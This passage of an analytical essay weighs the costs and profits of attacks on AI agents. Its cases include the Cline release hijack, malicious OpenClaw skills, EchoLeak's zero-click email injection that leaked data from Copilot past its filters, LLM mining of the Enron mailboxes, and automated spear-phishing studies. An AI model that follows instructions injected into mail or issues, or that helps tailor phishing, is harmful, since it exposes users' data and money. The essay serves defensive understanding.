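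At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, the attacker used a stolen token to publish a new version of Cline. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a database of software security problems, records only one change from the previous release: installing Cline now also installed OpenClaw. Within about eight hours, Cline's developers had published a corrected version and revoked the token. The attack affected only Cline's command-line version, not its code editor extensions, according to Plushcap's *Post-mortem*.

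The tampered version had about 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) treats each download as a separate machine. This probably overstates the number of machines, since one developer can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

The harm was small compared with what the attacker could have done. Cline's developers wrote that "no malicious code was delivered", because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. skybrian (2026), in *Postmortem*, objected that installing it did not seem benign. The objection is fair, since thousands of people may have received a powerful agent they had not asked for, which other attackers could try to exploit. But OpenClaw did not send the attacker any passwords or money. The attacker's motive is unclear, and the same method would have worked just as well to install Atomic Stealer.

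The attack combines the two cost curves. Let F be the cost of attacking the project, p the chance that the attack works, N the number of machines that then install the tampered release, and v the average gain from each machine. The expected profit is

p · N · v − F

Suppose an attacker spends $200 worth of time studying the project and has a 1% chance of success. If 4,000 machines install the release and each is worth $10, the attack brings in $400 on average, twice its cost. Spending the same $200 on attacking one developer's computer, with the same chance of success, would bring in 10 cents on average. The attacker can afford to study the project carefully because each additional machine adds to the value of success but not to the cost of the study.

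Khan's post probably reduced F further for whoever copied the method. Public warnings help other projects fix the same flaw, but they also spare attackers the work of finding it. Willison blames Cline's developers for not acting promptly on the report. The eight days between the warning and the attack were enough time for somebody to read about the flaw and use it.

### Choosing users by their software

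Both incidents resemble watering-hole attacks, with software in place of the website. But attackers can select victims more precisely with software than the VOHO campaign did with local websites, because someone who installs a wallet tracker very likely has a wallet.

Suppose that one internet user in 200 has a cryptocurrency wallet worth stealing, and that half of the people who install a wallet tracker do. Disguising a malicious skill as a wallet tracker then reaches a group with 100 times the share of viable targets, without the attacker having to identify anyone. The attacker's cost grows with the number of disguises rather than the number of victims, so adding a Polymarket skill to a set of wallet trackers costs the same however many gamblers install it.

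This weakens Herley's division between mass and targeted attacks, which assumes that valuable victims take work to find. Users of specialised software do part of that work for the attacker when they install it. Cline's users are programmers, whose machines often hold keys to other software and to company systems. An attacker can target all of them through the project after studying just one assistant.

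Traditional watering-hole attacks such as VOHO relied on flaws in visitors' software, but a malicious skill or package update needs no such flaw, because the user has already agreed to install it. Updates can also reach people who installed the software months earlier, when it was safe.

However, this kind of selection works only for groups. An attacker who wants one executive's contracts gains little from a popular YouTube skill unless the executive installs it. Defenders also benefit from the concentration. ClawHub can remove a skill for everybody at once, and Cline's developers ended the attack by replacing one release. Bulk uploading also makes detection easier, since the 335 ClawHavoc skills were so similar that finding one helped identify the rest.

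Attackers who understand these costs will probably put more work into targeting agents that can affect a widely used product than into targeting individual users' agents. No source in this section predicts this, but Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub offers some support. More than half of the 43 attacks they found were aimed at an agent run by a particular project. Many of those attackers may have been researchers, so it is too early to say that thieves prefer these targets.

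### Later campaigns

Criminals kept using skills to spread malware. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on attackers who had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Waiting to add the code lets an attacker build an audience while scanners have nothing to find. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although some people may have downloaded them only while they were harmless.

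ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July with fake versions of popular skills for coding agents. On November 26 AIR counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malware. Most were copies of other repositories, so the count is a poor measure of the number of victims. But 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to put the malware there. As with Cline, access to one account let the attacker reach other people through software they already trusted, but this attack used ordinary malware and didn't need to fool a model.

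*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports another count of malicious skills, by the security company Acronis. None of these counts measures what the attackers earned. The best evidence of profit is indirect. More than three months after Koi exposed ClawHavoc, Unit 42 found that the campaign's original server was still in use for new malicious skills. The thefts may have been paying for the server, or it may have cost so little that an occasional stolen wallet would justify keeping it.

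## The EchoLeak flaw and the Enron email experiment: injection aimed at chosen victims

Email is a better way than a malicious skill to target one particular person, because anyone who knows the person's address can send text that their AI assistant may read. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, leak a company's confidential data. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak.

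Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions take effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question about work and Copilot, searching the employee's mail and files, retrieves the email along with other material. Copilot then follows the instructions and puts sensitive details into its answer in a form that makes the employee's software send them to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

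Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on where Copilot's answers could send data, but Aim found a way past each. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim made it public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The AI Incident Database also reports no known victims. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in actual use, though only researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

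### What the attacker needed

The attacker needed no account at the victim's company. But the employee had to use Copilot at least occasionally, the email had to get through the spam filter, and Copilot had to have access to something worth stealing.

An outsider could often guess who had Copilot, since more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Most companies also have to accept email from strangers. It is harder to tell from outside what an assistant can read, because a job title suggests which files a person can open but not whether they currently include, for example, merger plans.

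Finding the EchoLeak flaw was a fixed cost. Once Aim had a working email, sending it to a thousand companies would have cost little more than sending it to one, as in a mass attack. But each extra email would have made discovery more likely, so a criminal would still have had a reason to choose victims carefully, as the first known user of the Coruna iPhone exploits did.

EchoLeak also reduced the work of sorting through stolen files. The injected text instructed the victim's Copilot assistant, which the employer paid for, to pick out the most sensitive details it could find.

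### Targeted injections since EchoLeak

Researchers have kept finding similar flaws. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one in Copilot's search function that could expose emails, private files and login codes after a single click. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another, which Microsoft patched in August. The security company Varonis discovered both. In each case, the attacker had to get a person to open a specially made link, as in ordinary phishing.

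The phishing emails Barracuda reported in October are closer to a real targeted attack. According to Mascellino, the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass sender-reputation filters. If the recipient overlooked the email, the injected text could make their assistant present it as urgent. Barracuda did not say how many people received such emails.

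Barracuda also described an invoice email with text instructing the reader's assistant to falsely list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task. This is business email compromise carried out through the assistant's summary, and an employee still has to make the payment. Barracuda listed it among real-world examples but reported no victim or loss.

The few publicly confirmed targeted injections include the theft from the Grok-linked wallet, the attack on Cline's GitHub assistant and the few dozen attempts that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. The sources cited here contain no confirmed case of a criminal using an injected email to steal from a chosen person's or company's assistant. Such thefts may have gone unnoticed, since an attack like EchoLeak gives the victim little sign of it. A simpler possible explanation for the lack of cases is that criminals have easier ways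 to make money.

### Reading everyone's mail

Herley's argument that most people are not worth a targeted attack assumes that somebody has to spend time on each victim. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues challenged this assumption in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025). They wrote that attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and using the same low-effort attack on millions. A language model could make it practical to tailor an attack to each of the millions.

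They express the value of an attack as

value = (profit per exploit) × (number of people affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit)

The cost of finding a flaw is mostly fixed, so attackers prefer popular software. They also tend to do the same thing to every victim, such as encrypting files and demanding a ransom, because working out what each person would pay most for takes labor. A model could increase the profit per exploit by reading each victim's files. It could also reduce the cost of finding flaws, which would make software with few users worth attacking.

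Carlini and colleagues tested the first idea on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing the false results cost nothing.

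The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to. The model correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a coworker, which a blackmailer could use. It could draw on the employee's whole correspondence, so no single email had to mention the affair outright.

This second search cost several thousand dollars. If it cost $3,000, or $20 per mailbox, a blackmailer who found only this one secret would have to get more than $3,000 for it to profit. At a hundredth of the price, the blackmailer would need just more than $30. Such a drop is plausible, since Carlini and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years.

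They warned that people used email differently in Enron's time and sent passwords by email more often, so the counts are a poor guide to what a modern mailbox contains. They also judged that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. The experiment did not involve blackmailing anyone, so it could not show whether a victim would pay.

Cheaper models would probably help attackers less in two of their other tests. In one, a model searched a million random images from the web for sensitive financial information, at about one cent per image. It found only 12 real cases, so each one cost more than $800. Even a tenfold drop in the price per image would leave the cost of each case above $80.

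In the other, a model operated a bank's website and filled in the forms for a $500 transfer, at a cost of about $3. The bank asks customers for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, so a thief would still have had to get past that check. The model made the theft cheaper to attempt but did not solve the problem of collecting the money. Blackmail may be different, because a victim who decides to pay can send cryptocurrency.

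### Three cents per person

Carlini and colleagues assumed that models could write convincing phishing emails tailored to each victim. Researchers have tested this on people since 2023, when *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues) found that a model still did worse than human writers. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using rules for persuasive phishing.

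A year later the gap had closed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a program that searched the web for information about each target, then wrote and sent an email. In a test on 101 people, 54% of recipients clicked in the program's emails, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic phishing email. Researching and writing to one person took about 34 minutes by hand, while the program did it for about four cents.

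Each group had only about 25 people, and they were easy to find online because they had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email about research opportunities, so a message written for students in general worked as well as one tailored to each student. This result supports targeting groups, but it is weak evidence that tailoring messages to individuals is worth even four cents.

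In a much larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing awareness training. Their program started with only email addresses and used models that anyone can run on their own computers.

| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
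| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Personalised by a model | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

The automated emails cost about three cents each. Writing 100 personalised emails by hand took almost 12 hours, or about seven minutes each. The hand-written emails were still more than twice as effective as the automated ones, although they went to only 100 recipients.

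The 10% may be too low for an ordinary office, because recipients had received training material a week before the first emails. It may also be too high, because the university let the emails bypass its spam filter, though that filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate test.

Personalisation seems to have come closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it. Czybik and colleagues report a near-tripling, but this probably overstates the effect, because the personalised emails went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to other recipients. Among people with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on the generic emails, depending on the group.

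People with the most public information about them were about half as likely to click on a personalised email as people with little. The program wrote vaguer emails when it had more material. The first group may also have been more cautious, although they were not significantly less likely to click on the generic emails.

### From clicks to money

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used the results from their 101 participants to estimate an attacker's profits. Since a click earns nothing by itself, they used data from legitimate online businesses to estimate the share of clicks that lead to money, with a middle value of 2.35%. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136 and estimated that building the program costs $16,120. An attacker in a country with average wages would then break even after targeting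 9,878 people.

That figure depends on the 54% click rate. At the 10% rate Czybik and colleagues measured, with everything else unchanged, the attacker would have to target about 69,000 people. An attacker who can get the software more cheaply would need fewer targets. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

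Their finding that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is therefore best read as a calculation from assumed revenues. The fall in cost is much better established, because two teams independently arrived at three to four cents per email.

### The same attack at $20 and at four cents

Prompt injection aimed at companies should get cheaper in the same way. A model can read thousands of job advertisements and company websites to find out who uses an agent and what the agent probably does. Herley's condition requires a telling trait to be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. Cheaper research lowers T, the share of attacks that have to succeed, and gives the attacker more traits to choose from. It does not raise d, the share of companies with an agent that has valuable access and would obey the injected text.

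Suppose an attacker is considering 10,000 companies, of which ten are viable, and keeps $1,000 from each success. Researching a company costs $20 by hand, about the cost of 34 minutes of work at the average American wage, or four cents if automated. The attacker can also look for a trait shared by five of the ten viable companies and only 50 of the others. The table ignores the cost of developing the injection, which is the same in both cases.

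| Plan | Profit at $20 per company | Profit at 4 cents per company |
|---|---|---|
| Attack all 10,000 companies | −$190,000 | $9,600 |
| Attack only the 55 with the trait | $3,900 | $4,998 |
| Attack all, but only one company in 100,000 is viable | −$199,900 | −$300 |
| Attack all, but keep the money from only one success in 50 | −$199,800 | −$200 |

An attacker who spends $20 per target has a T/d of 20 and has to be selective. A second attacker, who spends four cents, has a T/d of 0.04 and does better by attacking everyone. The second attacker therefore also reaches the five viable companies without the trait, which were safe from the first. Smaller victims also become worth attacking, because an attacker who targets everyone needs $20,000 from each success to break even at $20 per target, but only $40 at four cents.

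The last two rows show that even at four cents per company, tailoring an attack is unprofitable if very few agents are vulnerable or the attacker can rarely keep the money.

The example also assumes that tailoring helps against an agent. The phishing studies measured how people respond to details about their own work, and nobody seems to have measured whether a model is more likely to follow instructions in an email that mentions the right project. Tailoring could still help in an attack like EchoLeak, where the assistant has to retrieve the email while answering a question about something else. Research on a particular agent's tools and permissions may help an attacker more than research on its user, but it is harder to do from public sources.

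### Who is worth targeting

None of these sources ranks users by how attractive they are as targets for injection. If the reasoning above is right, the most exposed will be users who visibly use an agent, give it access to money or valuable secrets, and let it read messages from strangers.

An accounts department fits this description well if its company has announced that an agent handles its invoices. The department has to accept email from strangers, and a single false payment can be large. Maintainers of popular software are in a similar position if they let an agent read every new issue, as Cline's did. A recruiter's agent reads even more documents from strangers, but it is a less attractive target if it can only rank applicants.

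A wealthy executive whose assistant reads only messages from known contacts may be a worse target than a junior bookkeeper, because the attacker would first have to break into a contact's account. That would bring back the labor that automation was supposed to remove. Ordinary people with agents at home should remain mostly of interest to mass attackers because they have less to steal. At four cents per attempt, having less to steal protects them less from targeted attacks, especially if their agents can make irreversible payments.

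Companies can change some of these conditions. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside emails in certain situations. This stops Copilot from using an attacker's emails in those situations, but makes it less useful, because it may also ignore an important message from a customer. A company could also let one agent read strangers' emails and have a different agent make payments.

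Czybik and colleagues recommend that people reduce the personal information that others can link to their email addresses. This would make automated research harder, but their results suggest it should not be the main defense. The people with the most information online were the least likely to click.

### Automated defenses

Defenders can use the same models. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified about 97% of 363 phishing emails, including all of those their program had written for real people. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so few in the test, the true rate of false alarms could easily be 10%, which would make the filter hardly practical for an office.

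Screening an email cost 0.3 to 0.9 cents, less than writing a tailored one. However, the defender has to pay to check every email, not only the malicious ones. If one email in 100 is an attack, the defender spends 30 to 90 cents per attack, many times what the attacker spends. Heiding and colleagues still estimate that most models would prevent larger losses than they cost to run. A screening model also has to read the attacker's text, so it may itself be vulnerable to injection.

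Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a more optimistic argument for defenders, based on using several defenses in a row. If each of n defenses fails against an attempt with probability p, and the attacker makes N independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Suppose that each defense fails one time in ten. With three defenses, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With six, the chance is 0.1%. To have the same chance against six defenses as against three, the attacker would have to pay for about a thousand times as many attempts, which could cancel out most of the fall in the cost of tailoring.

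This is a mathematical model, not a measurement, and it assumes that the defenses fail independently. Two filters built on the same language model may well miss the same attacks. Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they get past a defense, they can always get past it again. Such an attacker beats all six defenses after an average of 54 failed attempts, while an attacker who doesn't learn would succeed about once in a million attempts. Aim's researchers worked in much the same way when they found a way past each of Copilot's safeguards.

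In Lohn's model, defenders who detect enough of the failed attempts can still stop an attacker who learns from them. But an attacker can avoid most of that detection by testing on their own copy of the assistant first. The company that runs the assistant may notice these tests, although it cannot monitor a model running on the attacker's own computer.

### People may still be easier to fool

Cheap tailoring also makes it easier to deceive people directly. An attacker can spend three cents to send an employee an email with perhaps a one-in-ten chance of getting a click, without knowing whether the employee has an assistant or what it can read. An attack like EchoLeak requires somebody to find a rare flaw, and the attack may stop working overnight. We would therefore expect criminals to attack mostly people, as Proofpoint observes they still do, even if the models they use keep improving.

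The two methods may increasingly merge. Underhill (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* that researchers at the security company Permiso used text in emails to put false security alerts into Copilot's summaries. Andi Ahmeti of Permiso said the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the text became once it appeared in the assistant's window. Such an attack can work even if the assistant isn't permitted to make payments or send files, because it only has to repeat a false message to a person who is. This gives the attacker many more agents to choose from, but the person has a chance to notice that something is wrong.
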